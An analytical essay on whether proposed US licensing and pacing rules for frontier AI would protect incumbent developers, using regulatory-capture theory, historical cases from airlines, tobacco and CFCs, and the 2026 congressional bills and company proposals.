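Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. The rivals then have to charge more, so the company can raise its price too. Its profit changes by roughly the number of units it sells times the price rise, minus its own extra cost. For example, suppose a company sells 100 million subscriptions a year, and a rule costs it $10 million but lets it charge 20 cents more per subscription. It collects an extra $20 million and ends up $10 million ahead,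 as long as few customers leave. No rival has to go bankrupt, and the company doesn't have to lose money first, as it would in a price war.

Amazon's 2021 campaign for a $15 federal minimum wage fits the pattern. Amazon had paid at least that much since 2018, while many smaller retailers paid less. Amazon may also have thought the policy was fair. We can use the theory to identify who gains from a rule, but not to settle why someone asked for it.

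### Where the burden comes from

A safety evaluation costs about the same whether ten thousand or a hundred million people will use the model, so a large developer can spread the cost over far more sales. In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the conservative commentator Erick Erickson objects on this ground to the outside audits that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require. Erickson points out that Amodei's essay left out product liability, the duty to pay for harm a product causes. Liability grows with that harm, so it would cost a large company more.

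Waiting for a licence also costs money, because a company must keep paying its staff and renting computers. An incumbent waiting for approval of its next model has the same costs, but it can keep selling its last one. Established firms can lengthen a newcomer's wait if the law lets them object, as in trucking.

The criteria for a licence can also protect existing companies, because officials who have to decide what a responsible developer looks like will study the developers they know. In 2021 Mark Zuckerberg proposed to Congress that large online platforms should keep their legal protection for users' posts only if they had adequate systems for finding unlawful content, and Facebook had already built such systems.

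For AI, the choice of licensing criteria could exclude a whole type of competitor: developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, lists safeguards that a governance system might encourage, including monitoring how people use a model. But in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he notes that open-weight developers often cannot monitor use, and that anyone who has the model can remove its safeguards, often cheaply. If a licence required everything that companies with closed models do, an open-weight developer could fail to qualify however much it spent.

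New rules often exempt existing products because lawmakers are reluctant to take away things that people already use. With AI, the effect of an exemption would depend largely on how much a model could change and still count as the same product. Ball reports that companies adjust their models almost weekly. Under a loose definition, an incumbent could keep improving an exempt model while a newcomer waited for permission to sell its first.

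Incumbents might also gain influence over the body that sets the standards. Regulators need people who understand advanced models, and many of those people work, or used to work, for the companies that build them. A committee drawn from the leading developers could raise the required standard each time those developers improved their own methods. Ball proposes that the government authorize several competing private certifiers and let developers choose whether to join, so that there is no single body for incumbents to take over. Competition also gives each certifier a reason to be lenient with its customers, which could lead to corrosive capture, and Ball's plan includes safeguards against this.

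### A worked example

How much a licence protects existing companies depends heavily on its design. In a hypothetical example, a licence requires every developer to spend $10 million a year on testing, paperwork and legal work. That is 0.05% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $20 billion, about 1.7% for one that brings in $600 million and 10% for one that brings in $100 million. Relative to revenue, the burden on the smallest developer is 200 times that on the largest.

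Suppose each company must also wait six months before selling its new model. Smaller firms tend to grow faster, so assume the model would have added 10% to Large's annual revenue, 30% to Medium's and 60% to Small's. The wait would then cost Large $1 billion in sales, Medium $90 million and Small $30 million.

| Developer | Fixed cost only | Fixed cost and six-month wait | The same, with developers under $500 million exempt | Fee based on computing, no fixed cost, no wait |
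|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ($20 billion) | 0.05% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 0.2% |
| Medium ($600 million) | 1.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.25% |
| Small ($100 million) | 10% | 40% | 0% | 0.3% |

*Burden as a share of annual revenue. All figures are invented.*

The wait is far worse for Small, which might not survive losing 30% of a year's revenue on top of the paperwork. But the wait also costs Large 100 times as much as the paperwork does. A selfish incumbent would therefore accept the paperwork and fight the wait, or ask for a deadline after which it could release the model anyway.

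A revenue threshold changes which company bears the heaviest burden. An early draft of federal legislation in June 2026 covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. With that cut-off, Small pays nothing, which gives it an advantage over Large and a reason to stay under the threshold. The heaviest burden now falls on Medium, the company closest to becoming a serious rival to Large.

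Thresholds can also go out of date. Ball warns that a fixed threshold based on a model's characteristics, such as the computing power used to train it, will cover more models as the technology advances, eventually including those of small firms that may be unable to comply. Ball would regulate the largest companies rather than particular models.

The last column assumes that a public agency does the testing and recovers its costs with a fee of 0.5% of what each developer spends on computing. If Large spends $8 billion, Medium $300 million and Small $60 million, the fees are $40 million, $1.5 million and $300,000, which are nearly equal shares of revenue. If the first $500 million of computing were exempt from the fee, only Large would pay. But the fee would not prevent delays. If the agency had too few staff and took six months to test each model, Small would again lose 30% of its revenue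 and Large 5%.

### What happened in other industries

The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled routes and fares on US airlines from 1938 to 1978 and never approved a new trunk carrier, as the major airlines flying between big cities were called. Erickson uses that record to argue against AI rules, as Stigler did in 1971 to argue against regulation in general. The 1938 law gave certificates to the airlines already flying. Anyone else had to convince the Board that "public convenience and necessity" required another airline. Between 1950 and 1974 the Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the scheduled airline business and granted none.

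Passengers paid higher fares as a result. The Board did not control flights within a single state, and in the mid-1970s a ticket from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost about $19. A ticket for the slightly longer, regulated flight from Boston to Washington cost about $42. Most airlines also lobbied against deregulation, which suggests they valued the protection. But the Board did not make them especially rich, because they spent much of the gain competing with each other by flying half-empty planes more often. Most of the airlines that started after deregulation in 1978 failed, so the licence was not the only thing that had kept newcomers out.

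An airline licence was an outright barrier to entry. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, required no licence but imposed compliance costs and the risk of large fines. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded the outside vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained relative share.

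By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared in the market as a whole, but they lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. The study supports the claim that compliance risk pushes customers toward big suppliers, though it is weak evidence that the advantage lasts. Google and Facebook had lobbied to soften the law, so any market share they gained was a side effect of a rule they had not wanted.

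American drug regulation is an example of a licensing system that let competitors in. Before 1984, a company that wanted to sell a copy of a newer drug generally had to run its own clinical trials, even after the patent had expired. The Hatch-Waxman Act of that year let the company rely on the original trials if it could show that its copy delivered the same ingredient into the bloodstream in the same way. Every generic still needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration, and the Act also gave brand-name companies longer patents. Generic drugs went from 19% of prescriptions in 1984 to 43% in 1996, according to the Congressional Budget Office, partly because of changes in state pharmacy law, and they now fill about 90%. An AI law could do something similar by letting a small developer that builds on an approved model rely on the tests already done on that model.

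### The licensing proposals of 2023

The suspicion that AI companies want a licence comes mostly from 2023. On May 16 of that year, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits, and said new rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source work. OpenAI was then the clear leader, so a licence for the most capable models would have covered its own work first, then that of anyone who caught up.

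In July 2023, a group of 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and companies published a longer case for regulation, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The paper called for processes to set safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials could see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards. Options for enforcement included licences and an authority with the power to penalize violations. The researchers suggested starting with models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and admitted that their definition of frontier AI was too imprecise to put into law.

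Some of the standards in the paper resembled what the leading companies already did or planned to do, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and reviews by outside experts. Others would mainly have restrained the leaders. As an example of a stricter standard, the researchers suggested avoiding large jumps in capability from one model to the next, which a company trying to take over the market would be unlikely to volunteer for. They also warned that a badly balanced system could stifle innovation.

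Neither proposal became law, and OpenAI changed its position. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the wider change: by then the federal government was itself opposing state rules for advanced AI. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a Washington think tank.)

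In 2026 OpenAI was asking for federal rules again, but milder ones. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists frontier developers' voluntary commitments and their testing partnerships with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office, among the existing building blocks. The incumbents already have these arrangements.

In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed what appears to be the same company blueprint. The blueprint's central requirement is that CAISI evaluate a model before release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. In the worked example, these terms would leave the fixed cost but remove most of the wait. Large would lose little, but Small would still lose a tenth of its revenue unless the law exempted small developers.

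In practice, the largest companies already need something like a licence. In summer 2026 OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Trump administration later cleared a broad launch, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this made government approval a regular step in releasing frontier models. Such an informal system probably favors companies that officials already know, since a newcomer can't look up the criteria or appeal a refusal.

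### The three federal bills

Three proposals to regulate advanced AI were before Congress at the start of December 2026. All three will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless their sponsors reintroduce them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

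| Bill | Version | Developers covered | Before a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A July bill is in committee; a revised version came out in summary on November 19 | In the July bill, larger developers in tiers, with coverage based on research and development spending | No routine approval; private verifiers assess the largest developers |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3 | Developers of advanced models | The developer needs approval |
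| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developers of frontier models | Government staff test the model against federal standards |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would license verifiers rather than AI models. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, explains that licensed private organizations would assess whether each "very large" developer had an adequate plan for reducing catastrophic risk.

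The sponsors were clearly worried about small firms. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argued in a statement that basing coverage on research spending lets "smaller innovators" avoid unnecessary red tape. Research spending is probably a better test than revenue, because a revenue threshold would have excluded Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that investors valued at $32 billion before it had a product.

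The July bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent of the AI industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says officials would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers. If only one or two organizations qualified, they could become the bottleneck that causes the six-month wait.

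Trahan published a summary of a revised version in November, with the full text to follow, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined it. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards. Its sponsors promoted the July version as a way to avoid a patchwork of state laws, which incumbents also want to avoid. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place.

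Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only true licensing regime, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations, not officials, would do the assessments. In September Schiff had welcomed that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he called for the law to require independent monitors at all companies. Whether the licence would protect incumbents depends mostly on how it defines an advanced model and how fast the verifiers work. A definition that covered only the leading companies' newest models would burden those companies most. Ball warns that a fixed technical threshold could reach smaller developers within a few years.

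The SAFE AI Act is the strictest overall. The outline that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced described duties for "frontier labs" but gave no size threshold and no special rule for open-weight models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the draft that followed, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models even before internal use. The commerce secretary could block a release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. A small developer would not have to pay for its own auditor, because public staff would run the tests, but it would still have to prepare for them.

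The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve. This would preserve the leaders' advantage if every company had to slow down by the same proportion, but it would give other companies time to catch up if it applied only to the most capable models. Most of the act would take effect after 18 months, so today's leaders could release models under the old rules until then. Those models would in effect be exempt unless the new standards also covered models already on sale.

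Open-weight developers are the most exposed under any of these bills. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. An official would therefore have good safety reasons to be stricter about open releases. Incumbents would benefit from that strictness, since free models limit what they can charge. Erickson expects Meta's open models to suffer most from federal approval. That is more plausible than the column's other prediction, that approval based on model size would shut out start-ups, because a rule that covers only the biggest models would not affect most start-ups until they tried to build one.

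### Do the companies want this?

A common objection is that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers of this kind, and the record since 2023 mostly supports it. While Altman was praising regulation in public, OpenAI was asking European officials to lighten the EU's AI Act, as Time magazine reported in June 2023. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's 2024 safety bill. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers this autumn was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). This behavior fits corrosive capture, in which companies weaken the rules that apply to them, better than it fits an attempt to keep competitors out.

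But software developers have almost never needed a licence, so they have had few chances to lobby for a strict one. In industries that did have licences, established firms often came to defend rules they had not asked for. The largest American cigarette maker also supported federal regulation of tobacco. AI companies' interests could change too. In the worked example, an incumbent loses if it faces a long wait for approval, but gains if the licence requires only paperwork and the regulator has a deadline to decide. An incumbent could oppose a licensing bill for a year and then, once the bill looked certain to pass, ask only for a deadline and an exemption for the models it already sells.

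## When sincere campaigners and self-interested companies want the same rule

An established AI company that decided late to back a licensing bill would not have to invent a public argument for it, because campaigners with no stake in its profits would already have made one. Economists have studied such accidental partnerships since the 1980s under the name "bootleggers and Baptists," after two groups that once supported closing bars on Sundays.

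### Bootleggers and Baptists

Many American towns and states used to close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because they had no legal competition on that day. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle used the pair to explain why some companies want to keep costly regulations, which had puzzled him in government. He had joined a White House council that reviewed proposed regulations in 1976, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it, and that some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of costly rules.

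In Yandle's account, the Baptists give politicians a reason they can repeat in public, and the bootleggers supply money and organization. The two groups never need to meet or deceive each other. The regulator is also content, because a simple rule that applies to everyone is easy to enforce and leaves few decisions to get wrong.

The Baptists got the bars closed, but a Baptist who cared about drinking, and not just about bars, would also have wanted the police to arrest the bootleggers. The bootleggers wanted a law that closed the bars and did nothing else. Both groups could support the same bill while disagreeing about the most important clause, enforcement against bootleggers, and the Baptists might never notice that it was missing.

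The theory is easy to overuse. By 1999, according to Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, economists and lawyers had applied it to subjects as different as antitrust law and the North American trade agreement. Almost any rule makes somebody money, so finding a company that profits from a safety law proves very little. Comparing the law that passed with the one the campaigners would have written alone, and checking whether the company profits from the difference, is more informative. The American tobacco law of 2009 allows that comparison.

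### Why Philip Morris wanted a regulator

In March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no authority over cigarettes because Congress had never granted it. The tobacco companies had fought for that result. Within about a year Philip Morris, the largest of them, was asking Congress to give the FDA that authority.

Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone, of the University of California, San Francisco, studied why Philip Morris wanted regulation, using internal documents that lawsuits had forced the company to release. They concluded in 2005 that it was trying to repair its reputation, which was hurting its share price, its influence with politicians and the morale of its staff. Regulation would make it look like a responsible maker of a risky product that informed adults chose to use, and this would help it in court. Philip Morris also had a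 commercial reason, because it sold about half the cigarettes in the country, most of them Marlboros, and restrictions on advertising make it hard for smokers to hear about other brands.

The company negotiated the bill's main terms with congressional staff and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the leading advocacy group on the issue. A version passed the Senate in 2004 but failed in talks with the House. President Obama signed its successor, the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, in June 2009.

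Each side had made concessions. The campaigners got an agency with power over ingredients, marketing and new products. Philip Morris got a clause forbidding the FDA to ban cigarettes outright or require that they contain no nicotine. The law banned fruit and candy flavors in cigarettes but left out menthol, which accounted for more than a quarter of sales. Seven former federal health secretaries publicly objected to that exemption in 2008, pointing out that most Black smokers used menthols. Some tobacco researchers opposed the whole bill, including Michael Siegel of Boston University, who argued that it would put a federal seal of approval on a deadly product.

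The other big manufacturers, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, fought the bill. Its opponents called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", arguing that a market leader gains from any rule that makes it harder to advertise or launch a new brand. Both companies joined a lawsuit against the law two months after it passed, but Philip Morris did not. However, the law's menthol exemption helped Lorillard most, because the company made Newport, the best-selling menthol.

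### What happened to competition and to smokers

The law let tobacco products on sale on February 15, 2007 stay on the market without review. Products launched after that but before March 22, 2011 could stay while the FDA reviewed them if the company had filed its paperwork by the deadline. Newer products needed permission before they could be sold. Usually a company had to show that its product was "substantially equivalent" to an older one. The FDA cleared no new cigarettes for four years, until it issued its first decisions of this kind in June 2013.

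The law did not create the monopoly that Philip Morris's rivals had predicted. Philip Morris still had about half the market ten years later. The market did become more concentrated in 2015, but because Reynolds bought Lorillard. We can't know how many brands would have challenged Marlboro without the law, though probably few investors wanted to start a cigarette company in 2010.

The February 2007 date mattered much more for e-cigarettes. Hardly any were on sale then, so when the FDA extended its rules to them in 2016, almost the entire industry needed permission. Small companies filed most of the applications, which covered millions of products, and the FDA rejected nearly all of them. The first e-cigarette it authorized, in October 2021, belonged to Reynolds, which had opposed the law. Cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 needed no application, though most health authorities consider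 cigarettes far more dangerous. Despite the rules, unauthorized disposable e-cigarettes from China took a large share of sales.

Public health gained from the law, though how much is hard to measure. Companies could no longer label cigarettes "light" or "mild". The industry funds the FDA's tobacco work through fees of more than $700 million a year. Each company's fee rises with its market share, so the fees themselves do little to shut out small firms. Some of the money went to an advertising campaign that, by the FDA's own estimate, kept up to 587,000 teenagers from starting to smoke between 2014 and 2016. Adult smoking fell from about 21% in 2009 to about 11% in 2023, but it had already been falling for decades, and Congress raised the cigarette tax the same year it passed the law.

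The measures that would have hurt Philip Morris most have moved slowest. The FDA proposed a menthol ban in 2022, and the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025. The agency did not propose a limit on nicotine until that same month.

This looks like capture under the five-step test. A movement had its own demands, a company wanted a different version, the two negotiated directly, and Congress passed a compromise that gave the company legal stability and a protected product line. Yet the campaigners also got most of what they had wanted since the 1990s, when the industry was blocking all of it. A person could reasonably consider the law partly captured and still vote for it.

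### DuPont and the ozone treaty

In 1986 DuPont made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, the gases then used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Chemists had warned in 1974 that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont spent the next decade opposing regulation. But in September 1986 it said it would support an international limit, and a year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve CFC production by 1999. They later tightened this to a near-total ban.

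James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont expected to profit from the ban on CFCs. CFCs were a low-profit commodity, and DuPont was better placed than most competitors to sell patented substitutes at higher prices. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the treaty, disputed that DuPont had a lead in substitutes. The company had largely stopped its research on them in the early 1980s, and it changed position as the science grew firmer and American regulation came to look likely. The timing fits Parson's account somewhat better. As late as March 1988, DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs, which a company planning to profit from a ban would have had little reason to do. He reversed the decision within weeks, after a scientific panel reported that ozone loss was already measurable.

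Either way, the ban worked. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the ozone layer would recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The treaty did create a windfall. The US Environmental Protection Agency gave existing producers free permits to make CFCs, based on how much each had made in 1986, just as CFCs were about to become scarce. The agency estimated that the windfall could be worth billions of dollars. Congress responded in 1989 by taxing CFCs, which took much of the gain.

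### The companies call for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) recaps its three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Democratic governments would work with the industry to govern the speed of development. The United States would seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

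*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the direction. On September 29 the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

In the second essay, on November 30, Amodei moved from voluntary steps to law, proposing five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits, and pacing of the most advanced models. The speed limits are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without people. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. The government could also block training runs or releases, which comes close to a licensing system.

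Anthropic took some of these steps alone. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Fourteen days is roughly a fifth of the wait Amodei wants Congress to require of everyone. A company that fears losing ground to rivals who don't wait would be expected to do less alone than it asks of everyone, whether or not it is sincere. Amodei also rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", so his essay is far from what PauseAI wants.

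OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people so that people stay in control. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The commentator Stephen Downes (2026), writing under the same title, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, but the strictness of a rising limit does depend on who decides when to raise it.

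How these proposals would affect competition depends on which developers a law covers, but some parts would clearly burden the leading developers more than others.

| Proposal | Effect on a leading company | Effect on a smaller company the law covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments and outside audits | Small relative to revenue | Heavy relative to revenue |
| Evaluators inside the company | Some cost and less secrecy | The same intrusion on a much smaller staff |
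| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | Heavy if its newest model is far better than anything on sale | Light if it does its research with models already available |
| A rising limit on capability | Applies to it first | No effect until it catches up, then the cost of proving its safeguards |

An incumbent that only wanted to keep rivals out would ask for the first two and leave out the others. The last two would tend to shrink a leader's advantage, provided the companies behind it could keep making progress.

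### The antitrust waiver and the lawsuit

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to those that do not. But slowing down together raises a legal problem, because the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they offer. Amodei acknowledged this in September and wrote that it would help if the government would mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them.

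Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google six days after the essay appeared. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the complaint alleges that the executives' public agreement on September 12 was a deal to improve products more slowly than they would have under competition. It also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

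Several executives praising an essay on the same day is weak evidence of an agreement. But the plaintiffs usefully distinguish an agreement from a company slowing down by itself, or companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. They don't object to either of those, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

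In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Sherman Antitrust Act did not cover a publicity campaign by Pennsylvania railroads against long-distance truckers. The railroads had hired a publicity firm to turn the public and the governor against the truckers, and the firm made much of its material look like the work of independent groups. The governor vetoed a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads, and the truckers sued. The Court reasoned that companies have a right to ask the government for laws, even when they want those laws in order to hurt a competitor.

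American antitrust law discourages AI companies from agreeing privately to slow down, but it leaves them free to lobby together for a law that slows everyone. Companies that want a slowdown therefore have a reason to go to Congress, whether their motives are sincere or self-interested.

### The case for suspicion

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, accepts that many safety advocates are sincere and says it would be unfair to accuse them of trying to capture regulators. It casts them as the Baptists in the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation. The bootleggers are the large developers, who have a good reason to want protection because the market is too competitive for them. Five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, about ten more are close behind, and the price of a given quality of AI has fallen by around 80% since 2023.

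Public fear, in this account, makes it easier to lobby for protection. A company can look responsible by asking Congress for safety rules, when asking it to burden competitors would look selfish. Officials also depend on developers to explain the technology, which gives developers a chance to define the legal categories so that most of the burden falls on others. R Street also allows for a defensive motive, since a company that expects harsh rules may help write them simply to avoid something worse.

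R Street explains well why a company might behave this way, but its case that any company has done so is much weaker. It infers the lobbying from the incentive, and on the record so far, AI companies have mostly tried to soften rules. Its alternative, competing private certifiers, runs the same risk of leniency as Dean Ball's plan.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, has made the charge most often. In September he told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. If they did not want superintelligence, he wrote, they could agree among themselves not to build it, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He said they should stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel", and should be disciplined by product liability instead of an approval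 process. However, liability and approval can be combined, as they are in the SAFE AI Act draft.

After the November essay, Sacks made the same argument about fixed costs as the columnist Erick Erickson, and added that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. The argument applies to small models only if the law covers them, and Amodei was writing about frontier models. But campaigners might push to extend the law. As VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. If the advocates persuaded Congress to include those models, they would help the incumbents, even though their own aim was safety.

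Sacks uses both "cartel" and "moat", but they are different accusations. AI companies in a cartel would save money by spending less on racing one another. Companies outside the cartel could then catch up, so it would need a law that binds them too. Amodei wrote in November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Both someone sincerely afraid of an arms race and someone organizing a cartel would write that sentence.

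Not every critic wants less regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine and agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. Karpf's complaint is about who decides the pace, given that Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in The New Republic, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation was needed, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

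A cruder version of the charge is that the public alarm itself is staged. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. Erickson made a similar case in The Patriot Post, noting that The Wall Street Journal published its exclusive 18 minutes before Coxon posted. People who are about to make news often give one newspaper the story in advance, so the timing shows that Coxon planned the announcement, not that Anthropic was involved. Erickson also disclosed that Anthropic's own model, Claude, had written nearly all of the column and had concluded that the events looked like a campaign for regulatory capture. Claude's conclusion adds no evidence, even though Anthropic made the model.

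### Alexander's rebuttal

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered these accusations on October 15 in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He summarizes the critics as saying that the companies warn of extinction to advertise how powerful their products are, to distract people from present harms, or, most often, to get everyone but a few well-connected firms banned. He calls all of these accusations "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

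Independent experts worry too. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest prize for their work on deep learning, both began warning the public about AI in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

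Alexander overstates some of his evidence. The researchers who answer a survey about AI risk may be more worried than those who ignore it. He also writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, which is wrong about Hinton, who worked at Google for ten years before resigning to speak freely. Alexander's main point still holds, because people with nothing to gain from a licensing law share the fears of the people who run the companies.

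**Amodei and Altman voiced concern about AI risk before they founded their AI companies.** Alexander links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Amodei was not yet working in technology, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei talked on a podcast about getting AI organizations to cooperate so that they would not neglect safety in a race. Page Hedley, an adviser Amodei hired that year, suggested a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. The pacing essays propose recognizably the same idea nine years later. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

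This is the strongest of the three arguments, because nobody could have planted evidence thirteen years ahead for a company that did not yet exist, but it fits some people better than others. Alexander quotes Hedley's recollection, from The New Yorker, that Brockman kept answering the coalition idea by asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Brockman is one of the two executives named on OpenAI's November proposal. He may have changed his mind in the nine years since, and the story comes from someone on the other side of the argument, but it is not evidence of a lifelong concern.

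A company that wants favorable licensing rules takes a large risk by telling the public that its product might kill everyone, because people may ask for a ban instead. Senator Sanders responded to Coxon's warning by promising a bill that would ban superintelligence. According to Erickson's column, CNBC reported that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing would name backlash against AI as a risk to investors. Such warnings could also help plaintiffs prove that a company knew of a danger. Philip Morris took a much safer approach by seeking regulation without predicting a catastrophe.

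The argument shows that frightening the public would be a poor way to start a campaign for a licence. It doesn't cover a company that finds the public already frightened. Warning people then has little further downside for the company, and it only has to choose which law to support.

### What sincerity does not settle

Alexander persuasively rebuts the accusation he describes, of a conspiracy among people who don't believe what they say. R Street makes a different accusation, which evidence of sincerity cannot refute because Yandle's theory assumes that the Baptists are sincere. The tobacco law also shows that motives are an unreliable guide to the resulting law. The public gained a regulator even though few people trusted Philip Morris's motives, and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids accepted a bill that spared menthol even though it really did want fewer people to smoke.

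Yandle's two groups were separate people, but at Anthropic they may be the same people. Amodei's theory is that a careful company can pull the rest of the industry toward safer practices, and the November essay concedes that this "works better if you are the leading company". Someone who believes that will see a rule that keeps Anthropic ahead as good for safety, and won't feel selfish for supporting it. Such sincerity protects outsiders less than they might hope, because a more cynical executive might at least feel embarrassed.

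The theory also requires officials who will listen to the Baptists. *Bootleggers & Baptists*, a 2018 review of the theory, found that the arguments that win can vary dramatically from one administration to the next. Sacks told reporters that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), so the moral case has had little effect on this White House. Congress may soon be more receptive. Democrats take control of both houses in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), and their leaders have joined the calls for a bill.

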